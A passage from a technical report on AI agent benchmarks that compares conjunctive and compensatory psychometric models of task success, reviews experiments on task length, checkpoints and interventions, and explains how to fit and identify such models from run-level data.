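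The constant α shifts the overall success rate. As τ approaches 0, z approaches α plus the average of the m_k, so strong skills fully offset weak ones. As τ grows, z approaches α plus the smallest m_k. The earlier agent with abilities of 2 and −1, facing two demands of 0, has these chances when α is 0:

| τ | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| Very large (minimum) | 0.27 |

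When τ = 1 and abilities are equal, the formula matches the soft maximum from the extension of Hilton's model, apart from a constant that depends on the number of skills.

Estimating τ from real answers would directly measure how much AI abilities compensate for one another. Prunty and colleagues had suitable data, with six language models' answers to 19,535 questions and ratings of how much each question demands of eight capabilities. But they used simulations to set τ to 1. For each of five values of τ, they simulated 20 respondents and checked how well they could recover the respondents' abilities. The average correlation between true and estimated abilities rose from 0.79 at τ = 0 to 0.84 at τ = 1 and 0.85 at τ = 2. They chose 1 because the worst-estimated capability was estimated best at that value.

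This is a reasonable way to choose a usable measuring instrument, but each simulation used the same τ to generate and fit the answers, so it could not show which value describes real language models. Prunty and colleagues make the same point and leave the test on real tasks to future work. Until that test is done, their capability profiles depend on an untested assumption. In those profiles, all six language models were weakest at planning actions, reasoning about causes and tools, and keeping track of objects, and a different τ might change how large those weaknesses appear.

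### Adding four abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each language model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. A four-axis extension from 2026 replaces that number with separate abilities for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The extension is compensatory, but each benchmark has its own weight for each ability. It predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version did, a kind of gain that the compensatory model in Huang and colleagues' study could not achieve.

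The developers of the four-axis index also tried multiplying the abilities, but the estimates did not converge. A version with interaction terms converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. These results favor the compensatory form as a practical choice, but they are weak evidence about how AI abilities combine, because a conjunctive model could fail to converge on sparse data even if it were true. Only 6% of respondent-benchmark pairs had scores, about six per respondent, and even the compensatory version needed extra assumptions, such as that a new release in a series is usually better than the last.

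The scores are also averages over whole benchmarks. A benchmark may contain some questions that require only knowledge, some that require only reasoning and some that require both. Its average can then rise steadily with either ability, as a compensatory model predicts, even if every question that requires both is strictly conjunctive. Results on individual items are therefore much more informative about how the abilities combine.

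### Averages that penalize weakness

Some proposals use noncompensatory formulas to decide how to score an AI system. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to defining progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the average of scores in ten areas such as mathematics, vision and memory. With an ordinary average, excellent mathematics can hide a complete lack of long-term memory. Fourati's alternative starts from the generalized mean of the n scores s₁ to s_n:

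M_p = [(s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls toward 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. The proposed measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Proposed measure |
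|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends on the number chosen. With ten areas and one zero, a replacement 1,000 times larger would roughly double GPT-5's geometric mean, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

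Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But these percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier test would have given a different match. The measure behind the 24% reflects a judgment about what should count as general intelligence, and it is reasonable to hold that a system without memory should score low. The measure does not predict which tasks GPT-5 will solve, so the 24% is not evidence for or against a conjunctive model of success.

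## What observations would separate one hard component from accumulated errors?

The clearest evidence comes from recording where each run first goes wrong and from doing the suspected hard step for the agent. Repeated runs can show that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, but not whether a single step is responsible. Adding easy steps is a less reliable test because experiments show that lengthening a task can make its original steps harder, which is a problem for both explanations.

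### Four observations

The two ten-step tasks from the opening section, each with a 48% chance of success, show what each explanation predicts. One has a hard step at 53% and nine ordinary steps at 99%, and the other has ten ordinary steps at 93%. Suppose the hard step is the eighth and all steps are independent:

| Observation | One hard step | Accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Six runs of the task all end the same way | 3% of the time | 3% of the time |
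| Ten more ordinary steps added | Success falls to 44% | Success falls to 23% |
| Runs without an error after step 7, then after step 8 | 93%, then 49% | 60%, then 56% |
| Step 8 done for the agent | Success rises to 91% | Success rises to 52% |

The first row is identical because agreement between runs depends only on the overall chance of success. The row would change if the hard step required a skill the agent either has or lacks, because the runs would then nearly always agree.

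These predictions leave out recovery and dependence between steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) cites repeated runs of one benchmark in which a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the call before it was outside the usual sequence.

A checkpoint therefore needs a precise definition. It can record whether every step so far is right, or whether each step is right given its input, even if that input was already wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the second measure step accuracy. If an early mistake spoils everything after it, the first measure stays at zero for the rest of the run, but step accuracy can still show that the agent gets later steps right.

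### What a second run adds

Constant risk within tasks can produce METR's success curves, as the section on the hardest subtask explained. Zhao proves more than this. Suppose the agent completes a task of t minutes with chance

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k),

where Z is larger for riskier tasks and s sets the unit of time. As in the Weibull curve, the risk per minute falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao shows that a logistic success curve with slope β, measured in natural logarithms, can come from any k of at least β, provided that Z varies between tasks in the right way. With a slope of 0.8, which is typical of METR's agents, the risk within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.

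A second run of each task can tell these cases apart. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is

p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k),

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same Z. If S(t) is the average success rate at length t, the average chance of two successes is therefore S(2^(1/k) × t). On a logarithmic time axis, the curve for two successes has the same shape as the ordinary curve but is shifted toward shorter tasks by 1/k doublings. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the shift gives:

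| k | Risk during a task | Chance of two successes at two hours | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 0.33 | 50 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 0.36 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | Rises | 0.43 | 85 minutes |

More agreement between runs of the same task points to a higher k. When k is 2, success on any given kind of task drops steeply with length, so the average can fall as gradually as METR's curves only if tasks differ greatly in risk. Runs of the same task then mostly agree, because most tasks are either much safer or much riskier than average.

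The result assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed. Runs that share a fault agree more often, which makes k look too high. The result also assumes that the spread of risk between tasks is the same at every length. Interpreting k as a change in risk during a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as that hour would be as a task by itself.

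Zhao applied the method to METR's two public collections of individual runs. No agent's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs don't support Ord's conclusion that the risk falls as a task goes on. Among agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval lay entirely below 1 for all five in the older collection and nine of ten in the newer one. GPT-5's estimate of 1/k in the newer collection was 0.46, or a k of about 2.2.

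The evidence for rising risk is fragile, however. When Zhao used only tasks with timed human attempts, the interval stayed below 1 for three of the five agents in the older collection and none of the ten in the newer one. A k above 1 may also mean that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as risky for agents from the start, for example because they contain harder parts.

### Can unanimous failures reveal a missing skill?

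Unanimous failures can have several causes, so the 83% rate of unanimous results in METR's data is not enough to conclude that agents fail because they lack particular skills. A missing skill would produce unanimous failures, but so would a long series of moderately risky steps. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of twenty steps solves the task about 1% of the time, and six runs all fail 93% of the time. A broken checker or a fault shared by all the runs would also produce unanimous failures.

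Six failures are also weak evidence that success is impossible. An agent with a 39% chance of success fails six times in a row about 5% of the time, so six failures rule out only chances above about 39% at 95% confidence.

Mixed results are more informative about a missing skill, because even one success without a shortcut shows that the agent can do every required component at least sometimes. It may still usually fail one component, as in the task with a 53% step.

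### Doing the hard part for the agent

An intervention can test a particular component, as the experiment with supplied enumerations did for planning questions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEAF* with language-model agents controlling a simulated robot arm. Each of their 40 tasks contains a hidden obstacle that defeats the obvious approach. In one, a card lies flat on a board and is too thin to grip from above, so the agent has to slide it to the edge and grasp the part that sticks out. Xie and colleagues distinguish these traps from slips, such as a missed grasp, that a retry can fix.

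In one experiment, fresh agents started from failed first attempts and received different amounts of information. Telling an agent the hidden cause raised the recovery rate from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra. This was most of the gain from telling them the exact repair. For the Opus agent, then, working out the cause was the hard component, and carrying out the repair was comparatively easy.

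Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered in only 61% of runs when it knew the cause. It held the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus, so it still made execution errors after the diagnosis. The same task can have one dominant obstacle for one agent and several for another. But Xie and colleagues built every task around a trap, so their results can't show how common such obstacles are in ordinary work.

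An intervention is harder to interpret when the analyst chooses the step after seeing the failure, because repairing the step that happened to fail works well under both explanations. *CausalFlow* (2026) defines a repair as replacing one step of a failed run and rerunning everything after it. The replaced step looks decisive whenever the new run succeeds. If a run of either ten-step task first goes wrong at step 8, correcting that step and rerunning steps 9 and 10 leads to success 98% of the time in the task with one hard step and 86% of the time in the task with accumulated errors.

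Comparing where different runs fail is more useful. In the task with one hard step, 85% of failed runs have their first error at step 8, compared with 8% when errors accumulate. The analyst can then fix the suspected step in every run, including those that would have succeeded anyway, and compare the overall success rate with that of runs without the fix.

### The same steps in a longer task

Adding easy steps separates the explanations only if the original steps stay as hard as they were. Zhao tested this in four experiments whose main comparisons were fixed in advance. The task was a chain of small calculations. A language model received a starting number x₀ and two lists of numbers, a and b, and had to calculate

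x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

for each step k. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version, so Zhao could compare accuracy on the same 24 steps. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length. For the second language model, gpt-oss-20b, the lengths were 48 and 96, because it made almost no errors on shorter chains.

| Experiment | Shared steps | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps in the longer task (95% interval) |
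|---|---|---|
| First, Qwen3-8B | 24 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Second, Qwen3-8B | 24 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Second, Qwen3-8B with its recommended settings | 24 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Third, Qwen3-8B with its recommended settings | 24 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Fourth, gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With the recommended settings, most of the long task's extra failures in those steps occurred late. In the second experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

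The longer task differed in two ways: the prompt contained longer lists, and the language model had to produce more values. Zhao separated these by giving some runs the long lists but asking for only the first half of the values, which required an extra sentence in the prompt:

| Source of the loss | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
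| More values requested, and no extra sentence | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| The extra sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |

The longer lists accounted for the whole effect for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and for about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. Some of gpt-oss-20b's remaining loss came from 69 long runs that gave no readable answer, but even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, the total loss would have been at least 22.8 points. It isn't clear why longer lists hurt. Finding the right entry may be harder in a longer list, but the longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write 1.42 times as much text, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

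The second half of the chain was not inherently hard either. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate in each six-step block was 1.4% to 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task.

These are two fairly small language models working on one artificial task without tools, so the loss may be much larger or smaller for agents doing real work. But Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*. They selected questions that a language model had answered correctly three times out of three, and put several unrelated ones into the same prompt. With ten difficult science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. The baseline came from separate runs, so the loss was not just an effect of selecting questions the model had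 answered correctly by luck.

The failures in Li and colleagues' study were concentrated on particular questions. For a given language model, the questions that lost accuracy at one prompt size tended to lose it at others, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between language models was only 0.24. The open-weight language models shortened their reasoning by about the same proportion on every question, typically to less than a third with ten questions per prompt. Accuracy fell most on the questions that needed long reasoning. Adding an easy question to a prompt can therefore cause a failure on a hard one.

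In Zhao's chains, Qwen3-8B wrote more per step when the task was longer, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the losses in accuracy. The amount of text alone may not explain them either. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave language models many items to process, such as film reviews to classify, and found that the number of items affected accuracy more than the length of the text.

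Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest another mechanism. They studied repetitive tasks, including the chain that Zhao later adapted, and found that an independent risk of error at each step fitted the results badly. They propose that small errors in how a language model attends to its input build up with the length of the task, and that the answer goes wrong when the largest error crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of success on a task of length c is

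P = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r is the noise rate. If accuracy is 50% at 40 steps, this gives 94% at 20 steps and 16% at 80, whereas a constant risk per step gives 71% and 25%. The outcome depends on a largest value even though no step is intrinsically harder than the others, so a formula with a maximum in it is not evidence of a hard component.

### What this does to both explanations

An ordinary conjunctive model gives each component a fixed difficulty b_k. These experiments suggest that the difficulty also depends on the task around it, which one could write as

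P = σ(θ₁ − b₁ − δ₁(n)) × … × σ(θ_K − b_K − δ_K(n)),

where δ_k(n) is the extra difficulty of component k in a task of length n. If an analyst estimates the difficulties from short tasks and leaves out δ, the product will be too high for long ones.

The assumption of a constant risk per step fails for the same reason. In Zhao's first experiment, squaring each chain's success rate at 24 steps predicts an average of at least 76% at 48 steps, but the reported figures imply that the actual rate was at most 22%. A length-based curve fitted to tasks of many lengths can still describe the results, because it includes whatever extra difficulty comes with length. But an analyst can't use it to determine how much of the decline would disappear if the agent did the same work in separate pieces.

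A sharp fall in success when easy steps are added does not rule out the weakest-link explanation. The agent may be failing the easy steps, or the added steps may have made the hard one harder. Final success rates cannot show which happened. Zhao proves that whenever lengthening a task lowers its success rate, a model in which the early steps are unaffected can reproduce that decline exactly. To distinguish the two explanations, an analyst has to record success at a checkpoint inside both the original and the lengthened task.

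### Varying length and difficulty separately

Benchmark tasks that take people longer may also have harder parts, so separating the two effects requires tasks built for the purpose. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) comes close with sums that vary in both the number of terms and the number of digits per term. A small language model solved 93% of sums with three terms of three digits and roughly 60% of those with six terms of six digits. But extra digits make every addition harder, so varying only the hardest component would require putting one long number among short ones.

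A suitable experiment would use two versions of one component that take people about equally long but that the agent completes 90% and 50% of the time. Each version would appear in a short task with ten easy steps and in a long task with forty. If the agent has a 99% chance on each easy step, the models predict these success rates:

| Model | Short task, moderate component | Long task, moderate component | Short task, hard component | Long task, hard component |
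|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft maximum | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Length only | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Product, with the component one unit harder in long tasks | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The length-only row averages the product row over the two components, since the length-only model treats them as the same. The results would favor length alone if the component's difficulty made no difference, and the minimum if length made no difference. Under the product, lengthening the task multiplies the success rate by 0.74 whichever component it contains. A smaller effect of length on tasks with the hard component would favor the soft maximum, while a larger effect would suggest that the surrounding steps make the hard component harder. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.33 from one of 0.42 would take several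 hundred independent tasks in each cell.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, explains why the final success rates may not settle the question. Finding the same proportional effect at both lengths supports both the claim that the chances multiply and the claim that each change affects only its own part of the task. If the proportions differ, either claim could be wrong. Zhao's results make the second claim doubtful.

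The experiment therefore also needs what Sternberg calls a pure measure, which reflects a single part of the process. The component should come at the same step in every version, with checkpoints just before and after it. Among runs still correct at the first checkpoint, the share that pass the second measures success on the component. If that share is the same in short and long tasks, the component's difficulty is fixed and the final success rates can test how the chances combine. If the share falls in longer tasks, the analyst can estimate δ directly.

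Two extra conditions would help find the cause of such a fall. Giving the agent the long version's input but asking for only the short version's work would separate the effect of more input from that of more work. Completing the hard component for the agent would show how much the easy steps alone reduce success. One agent would be enough to study how steps combine, but testing whether abilities compensate for one another would still require agents with uneven skills.

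## How could a conjunctive model be fitted to agent benchmark data?

Software for fitting a conjunctive model already exists, and a researcher could fit one to a typical benchmark in an afternoon. Reaching a credible conclusion is harder, because it takes results from individual runs, a defensible list of the components each task requires, some agents with uneven abilities, and rival models that could plausibly fit the data better.

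### Record runs and checkpoints

The data should have one row per run. Suppose each task is to repair a program, so the agent has to find the faulty code and then write a fix that works:

| Agent | Task | Task family | Human time | Run | Found the faulty code | Repair works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | Date handling | 40 min | 1 | Yes | No |
| A | 17 | Date handling | 40 min | 2 | Yes | Yes |
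| A | 17 | Date handling | 40 min | 3 | No | No |

The table should also record the agent's language model, its scaffold and any step limit, because changing any of them makes it a different agent.

Most benchmarks publish only whether each run succeeded, which makes it hard to estimate an agent's chance of passing each step. Suppose two of an agent's eight runs succeed. An agent that finds the faulty code half the time, and fixes it half the time after finding it, would succeed in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of runs. So would an agent whose chances at those two steps are 7/8 and 2/7. Any pair of chances with a product of 0.25 fits the two successes exactly.

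Suppose an added checkpoint shows that seven of the eight runs found the faulty code, and two of those seven fixed it. These counts have a probability of 0.125 if the chances of finding and fixing the fault are 7/8 and 2/7, but only 0.005 if both are 0.5. The data are therefore 24 times as probable under the uneven pair, which is strong evidence for it. A developer would then have reason to work on the fix first, since perfecting it would raise the success rate from 25% to 88%, while perfecting the search would raise it to only 29%.

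A checkpoint has to be something a run cannot succeed without passing. Opening a particular file may not qualify, because the agent may be able to produce a working repair without opening it.

The analysis is much simpler when every stage has a checkpoint, because each component can have its own Rasch model, fitted to the runs that reached that stage. As in Whitely's model, skill at the first stage might still help at the second. One can test this by modeling the probability of passing the second stage as σ(θ₂ + cθ₁ − b₂) and estimating c. A value near 0 supports separate abilities, while a clearly positive value means that the first skill partly makes up for a lack of the second. Runs that reach the second stage may have been going well for some other reason, which would make that stage look easier than it is.

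### Decide what the components are

To fit a conjunctive model, an analyst needs a Q-matrix, which lists the components each task requires. The analyst should preferably write it before looking at the agents' results, because revising it until the model fits does not test the model.

One option is to rate the demands of each task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics that grade a question from 0 to "5 or above" on demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the formal sciences. A language model applied them to 16,108 benchmark questions. The ratings show how much of a skill a question requires, which a Q-matrix of zeros and ones does not, so they can serve as predictors of component difficulty.

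The Volume rubric is especially relevant to accumulated errors. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. It is much harder than one addition but requires no more mathematical skill. A conjunctive model can represent this directly if the researcher counts the repetitions and uses the count as the exponent in the Q-matrix, so that ten additions contribute σ(θ − b)¹⁰. A Volume rating from 0 to 5 can't serve as the exponent because it isn't a count of repetitions.

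Most published predictors based on these ratings are not conjunctive. Zhou and colleagues' main predictor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and has no fixed rule for combining demands. They also tried logistic regression, which is compensatory. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o, on questions like those used for training, the random forest scored 0.88 and logistic regression 0.85.

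A third predictor, closer to the question of this report, calculates a chance σ(a − d) for each demand from the language model's ability a and the demand level d. It then combines these chances using a generalized mean with exponent r. For GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.80 with the ordinary average (r = 1), 0.83 with r = 0.25 and 0.81 with the geometric mean (r = 0). The AUC was also highest at r = 0.25 for most of the other language models, which looks like evidence for partial compensation.

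I would not lean on it, and the reason is in the formula.

The geometric mean of 19 chances is the 19th root of their product, so it ranks questions in the same order as the product and has the same AUC. But one of the 19 inputs is how easy the question is to guess, which is 0 for an unguessable question. That zero makes the whole product zero, so at r = 0 the formula predicts certain failure on every such question. This handicap is unrelated to how abilities combine, and a fairer version would treat guessing as a minimum chance of success, like c_j in Sympson's model.

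Measurement layouts are a second way to use known demands. In Burden and colleagues' framework, the researcher chooses how abilities combine at each link: a product if both are necessary, a sum if one can replace the other, or a generalized mean for cases in between. A layout can therefore be compensatory, conjunctive or something in between. Burden and colleagues' published model of the Animal-AI agents is conjunctive because it multiplies navigation by vision. It also includes influences that are not abilities, namely a preference for turning left or right and a noise level for each agent. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which applies layouts to groups of agents, describes the same structure of partial performances that combine into one outcome. Prunty and colleagues' soft minimum lies between compensatory and conjunctive.

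Prunty and colleagues' work also shows that the ratings need careful checking. Two language models rated every question on 18 capabilities. For two of these, attention and remembering to carry out a plan, the rank correlation between the models' ratings was below 0.1, so the researchers dropped both. Correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Many of the 16 tended to be needed on the same questions, which made them hard to separate, so the researchers merged the closest ones, leaving eight. A researcher with a few hundred agent tasks will probably end up with two or three capabilities.

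Ratings of software tasks can be more concrete. Ge and colleagues used 15 features, including how widely the necessary changes are spread through the code, how complex the correct change is, and how hard it is to verify. Language models rated the features with access to the reference solution and, for some features, the codebase. A regression then turned the features into one difficulty per task.

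On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, this method gave an AUC of 0.84 for tasks held out of the regression's training data. Predicting from each agent's average success rate gave 0.72, and an item response model fitted to all the results gave 0.95. The features are clearly useful, but they miss a good part of what makes a task hard. Predictions were worse for benchmarks left out of the training data entirely, with a best AUC of 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, which tests software optimization.

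Ge and colleagues compared their compensatory sum of language-model and scaffold abilities with other rules. The sum had an AUC of 0.939 on held-out results, and the minimum and maximum of the two abilities both had 0.937. The comparison is a weak test, since it barely separates the hypothesis that the weaker component decides success from the hypothesis that the stronger one does. The near tie is unsurprising because every rule reduces an agent to a single number and compares it with a single difficulty. To test a conjunctive model of the repair task, a researcher would have to split the features between components. For example, the spread of the changes could predict how hard the fault is to find, and their complexity could predict how hard it is to fix.

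The last option is to estimate the components from the results alone, as the study of planning questions did with both compensatory and conjunctive models. This requires no annotation, but the components come without labels and may not correspond to anything an engineer could work on.

### Write down the likelihood

For agent i and task j, the conjunctive model gives the chance of success

P_ij = σ(a₁(θ_i1 − b_j1))^q_j1 × … × σ(a_K(θ_iK − b_jK))^q_jK.

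If the agent succeeds in y_ij of n_ij runs, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

Σ [y_ij log P_ij + (n_ij − y_ij) log(1 − P_ij)],

with the sum running over all pairs of agents and tasks. Pairs without runs contribute nothing, so gaps in the table are not a problem in themselves. For tasks with checkpoints, each stage k contributes its own term instead:

s_ijk log p_ijk + (m_ijk − s_ijk) log(1 − p_ijk),

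where m_ijk runs reached the stage, s_ijk of them passed it, and p_ijk is that component's factor in the product. In the repair example, the first stage has 7 passes out of 8 and the second has 2 out of 7. A benchmark can mix the two kinds of task.

Estimating every component difficulty freely is too ambitious for most benchmarks. With 200 tasks and three components there could be 600 of them. It is better to predict them from the ratings, as Embretson's GLTM does, and leave room for error:

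b_jk = w_k0 + w_k1 D_jk + v_f + u_j.

D_jk is the rated demand of task j on component k, v_f is an effect shared by the task's family f, and u_j is whatever else makes task j hard or easy. The model treats the family and task effects as draws from normal distributions centered on zero, which keeps them small unless the data support larger values. The formula also allows predictions for new tasks, whose difficulties could not have been estimated as free parameters.

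Ge and colleagues tested a version of their model with the same binomial likelihood, which treats an agent's runs on a task as independent. The unanimous results in METR's data contradict that assumption. If two runs of the same agent on the same task correlate at 0.6 after accounting for the model's predictions, eight runs provide only about as much information as one and a half independent ones. Treating them as eight independent runs would make the model's uncertainty estimates far too small. The simplest remedy is to add a random effect for each pair of agent and task, which allows a task to suit one agent unusually well without changing any agent's general ability.

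### Check that the data can identify the abilities

As in the Rasch model, the zero point of each component's scale is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Setting the average ability on each component to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 fixes both.

In Prunty and colleagues' simulations, giving each agent its own constant α made the agents' overall levels nearly impossible to recover. The estimated levels correlated only 0.12 with the true ones, compared with 0.98 when all agents shared one constant. Estimates of each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses correlated 0.92 with the truth in both cases.

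The component labels are also interchangeable unless something distinguishes the components in advance. A fit with "finding" and "fixing" exchanged is exactly as good, and three components can be labeled in six equally good ways. Tasks that require only one component show which label belongs to which component. For example, a task that names the faulty line and asks for a fix measures only fixing, while a task that asks for the location of a fault measures only finding.

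An agent's ability on a component is hard to estimate when every task requires that component to about the same degree. That ability acts almost like a ceiling on the agent's success rate, and the data contain little that could separate it from the agent's other abilities. In Prunty and colleagues' collection, for example, every question required language, and 97% required it at one of the two lowest levels.

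Wu, Martinková and Erosheva (2026), in *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models*, restate a widely used theorem that Xu proved in 2017 for models in which each skill is either present or absent. The theorem guarantees unique parameters if the Q-matrix contains two single-skill items for every skill, plus further items that distinguish having only that skill from having none. In DINA, only single-skill items can make this distinction, so meeting the condition requires three of them per skill, or 15 in total for five skills.

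This is sufficient but not always necessary. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (Gu and Xu, 2018) gives weaker conditions that a test designer can check from the Q-matrix and the list of possible skill combinations. Its results also cover cases where some combinations never occur, for instance because one skill is a prerequisite for another, which seems likely for agents too.

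Wu and colleagues extend the theory to skills that a respondent has to a degree d_k between 0 and 1. On each item, the respondent applies skill k with chance d_k. Combined with DINA, this gives

P = g_j + (1 − s_j − g_j) × d₁^q_j1 × … × d_K^q_jK,

which has the same form as Embretson's model with the parameters u and g. Under conditions on the Q-matrix similar to the older ones, they prove that the data narrow the item parameters down to finitely many possibilities. The formula is still more restrictive than the MLTM because d_k is the same on every item, so one task can't require more of a skill than another.

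All of these theorems assume that the researcher knows the exact probability of every pattern of answers, which in practice requires a very large number of respondents. A benchmark might have 30 agents. If two abilities each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, the two will differ by at least 1 in about nine or ten of the 30 agents. At a correlation of 0.9, the expected number is less than one. More tasks would measure each agent more precisely but would not increase the number of agents whose abilities differ this much.

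The researcher can create agents with different strengths by modifying one language model's tools or scaffold. Removing its search tool should make it worse at finding faults without much effect on its ability to fix them, and a scaffold that supplies the right file should make it better at finding them. Several such versions could be more useful than another dozen ordinary agents, although the researcher should use tasks that require only one ability to confirm that each change affected only the intended one.

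### Choose an estimation method

The likelihood can have several peaks. A success is evidence that every component went right, but a failure means only that at least one went wrong, so the fitted model may attribute the failure to the wrong component. Any method that climbs to the nearest peak needs many starting points. If the best few solutions fit about equally well but attribute failures to different components, the data do not identify the weak component.

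MCMC is the obvious first choice for a dataset of this size. Burden and colleagues used the No-U-Turn Sampler, an MCMC method that uses the slope of the probability surface to take long, efficient steps. They ran it in PyMC, a free Python library, with two chains of 1,000 steps each. Starting more chains from scattered points is an easy way to detect problems, since chains that have settled on different peaks will give different estimates. PyMC also lets the user specify any formula, including terms for family effects, repeated runs and checkpoints.

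Stochastic maximum likelihood is faster on large data sets. The usual version, Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro (MH-RM), draws plausible abilities given the current item parameters, moves the item parameters slightly toward values that fit those draws, and repeats with smaller and smaller steps. The R package mirt and the commercial program flexMIRT both offer it. *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2026) cites a 2015 comparison by Wang and Nydick in which MCMC recovered the parameters of conjunctive models better than MH-RM under various conditions.

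*Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) reports that estimating all abilities and item parameters together was much faster than MH-RM and more accurate on tests of 200 items or more. But those simulations had ten times as many people as items, whereas an agent benchmark usually has far more tasks than agents.

Tamano and Mochihashi's own method is variational, meaning it replaces a complicated distribution with the closest simple one. They built it for pupils whose skills grow with practice. After each answer, the method approximates what is known about the pupil's skills with a normal distribution, and it estimates the item parameters with a version of the EM algorithm that uses random draws. In their simulations, it recovered the skills accurately, while a compensatory version greatly underestimated them. Fixing all the discriminations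 at 1 was good enough in most cases, which can be useful when data are scarce.

For agents, one could drop the part of the model that describes learning, or use it for successive releases in a series of language models. After a failure on a task with two components, either ability could be the low one, so the plausible combinations form an L shape. The normal approximation replaces this shape with an oval. The difference matters less as results accumulate, but with few single-component tasks, the L shape may be the most important thing to report. With a few thousand pairs of agents and tasks, MCMC is fast enough that there is little reason to use the approximation.

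### Give the rivals a fair chance

Write x_j for the logarithm of human time and z_ijk for the margin a_k(θ_ik − b_jk) on component k. Five models cover the main possibilities:

| Model | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Length only | σ(θ_i − βx_j) |
| Length plus one latent difficulty | σ(θ_i − βx_j − u_j) |
| Weighted compensatory | σ(sum of z_ijk over the required components) |
| Conjunctive | Product of σ(z_ijk) over the required components |
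| Conjunctive plus length | The same product, with λx_j added to every b_jk |

The compensatory and conjunctive models here have the same parameters and use the same ratings. They differ only in whether the margins go into one logistic function together or into separate ones. Earlier comparisons often didn't match the models this closely. The compensatory model should also be fitted with length included, since otherwise the last model could do better just because length is informative.

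There are two reasonable ways to add task length to the conjunctive model. One, used in the table, is to make every component harder in longer tasks, as the experiments with lengthened chains suggest. The other is to multiply the product by 2^(−t/h_i), which represents a constant risk of slips in the rest of the work. The researcher should pick one before seeing the scores, or report both.

Prunty and colleagues' soft minimum is also worth fitting with τ left free, because an interval for τ is more informative than knowing which model ranks first. If the interval runs from almost full compensation to almost none, the data are insufficient to determine how much abilities compensate for one another, however the five models rank.

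### Simulate before collecting the data

Comparing models is useful only if the comparison would usually identify the right one. Tamano and colleagues simulated conjunctive data and fitted a compensatory model to it, which is the basic set-up for checking this. A researcher planning a comparison would extend the check by generating data from each of the five models in turn and fitting all five to each dataset.

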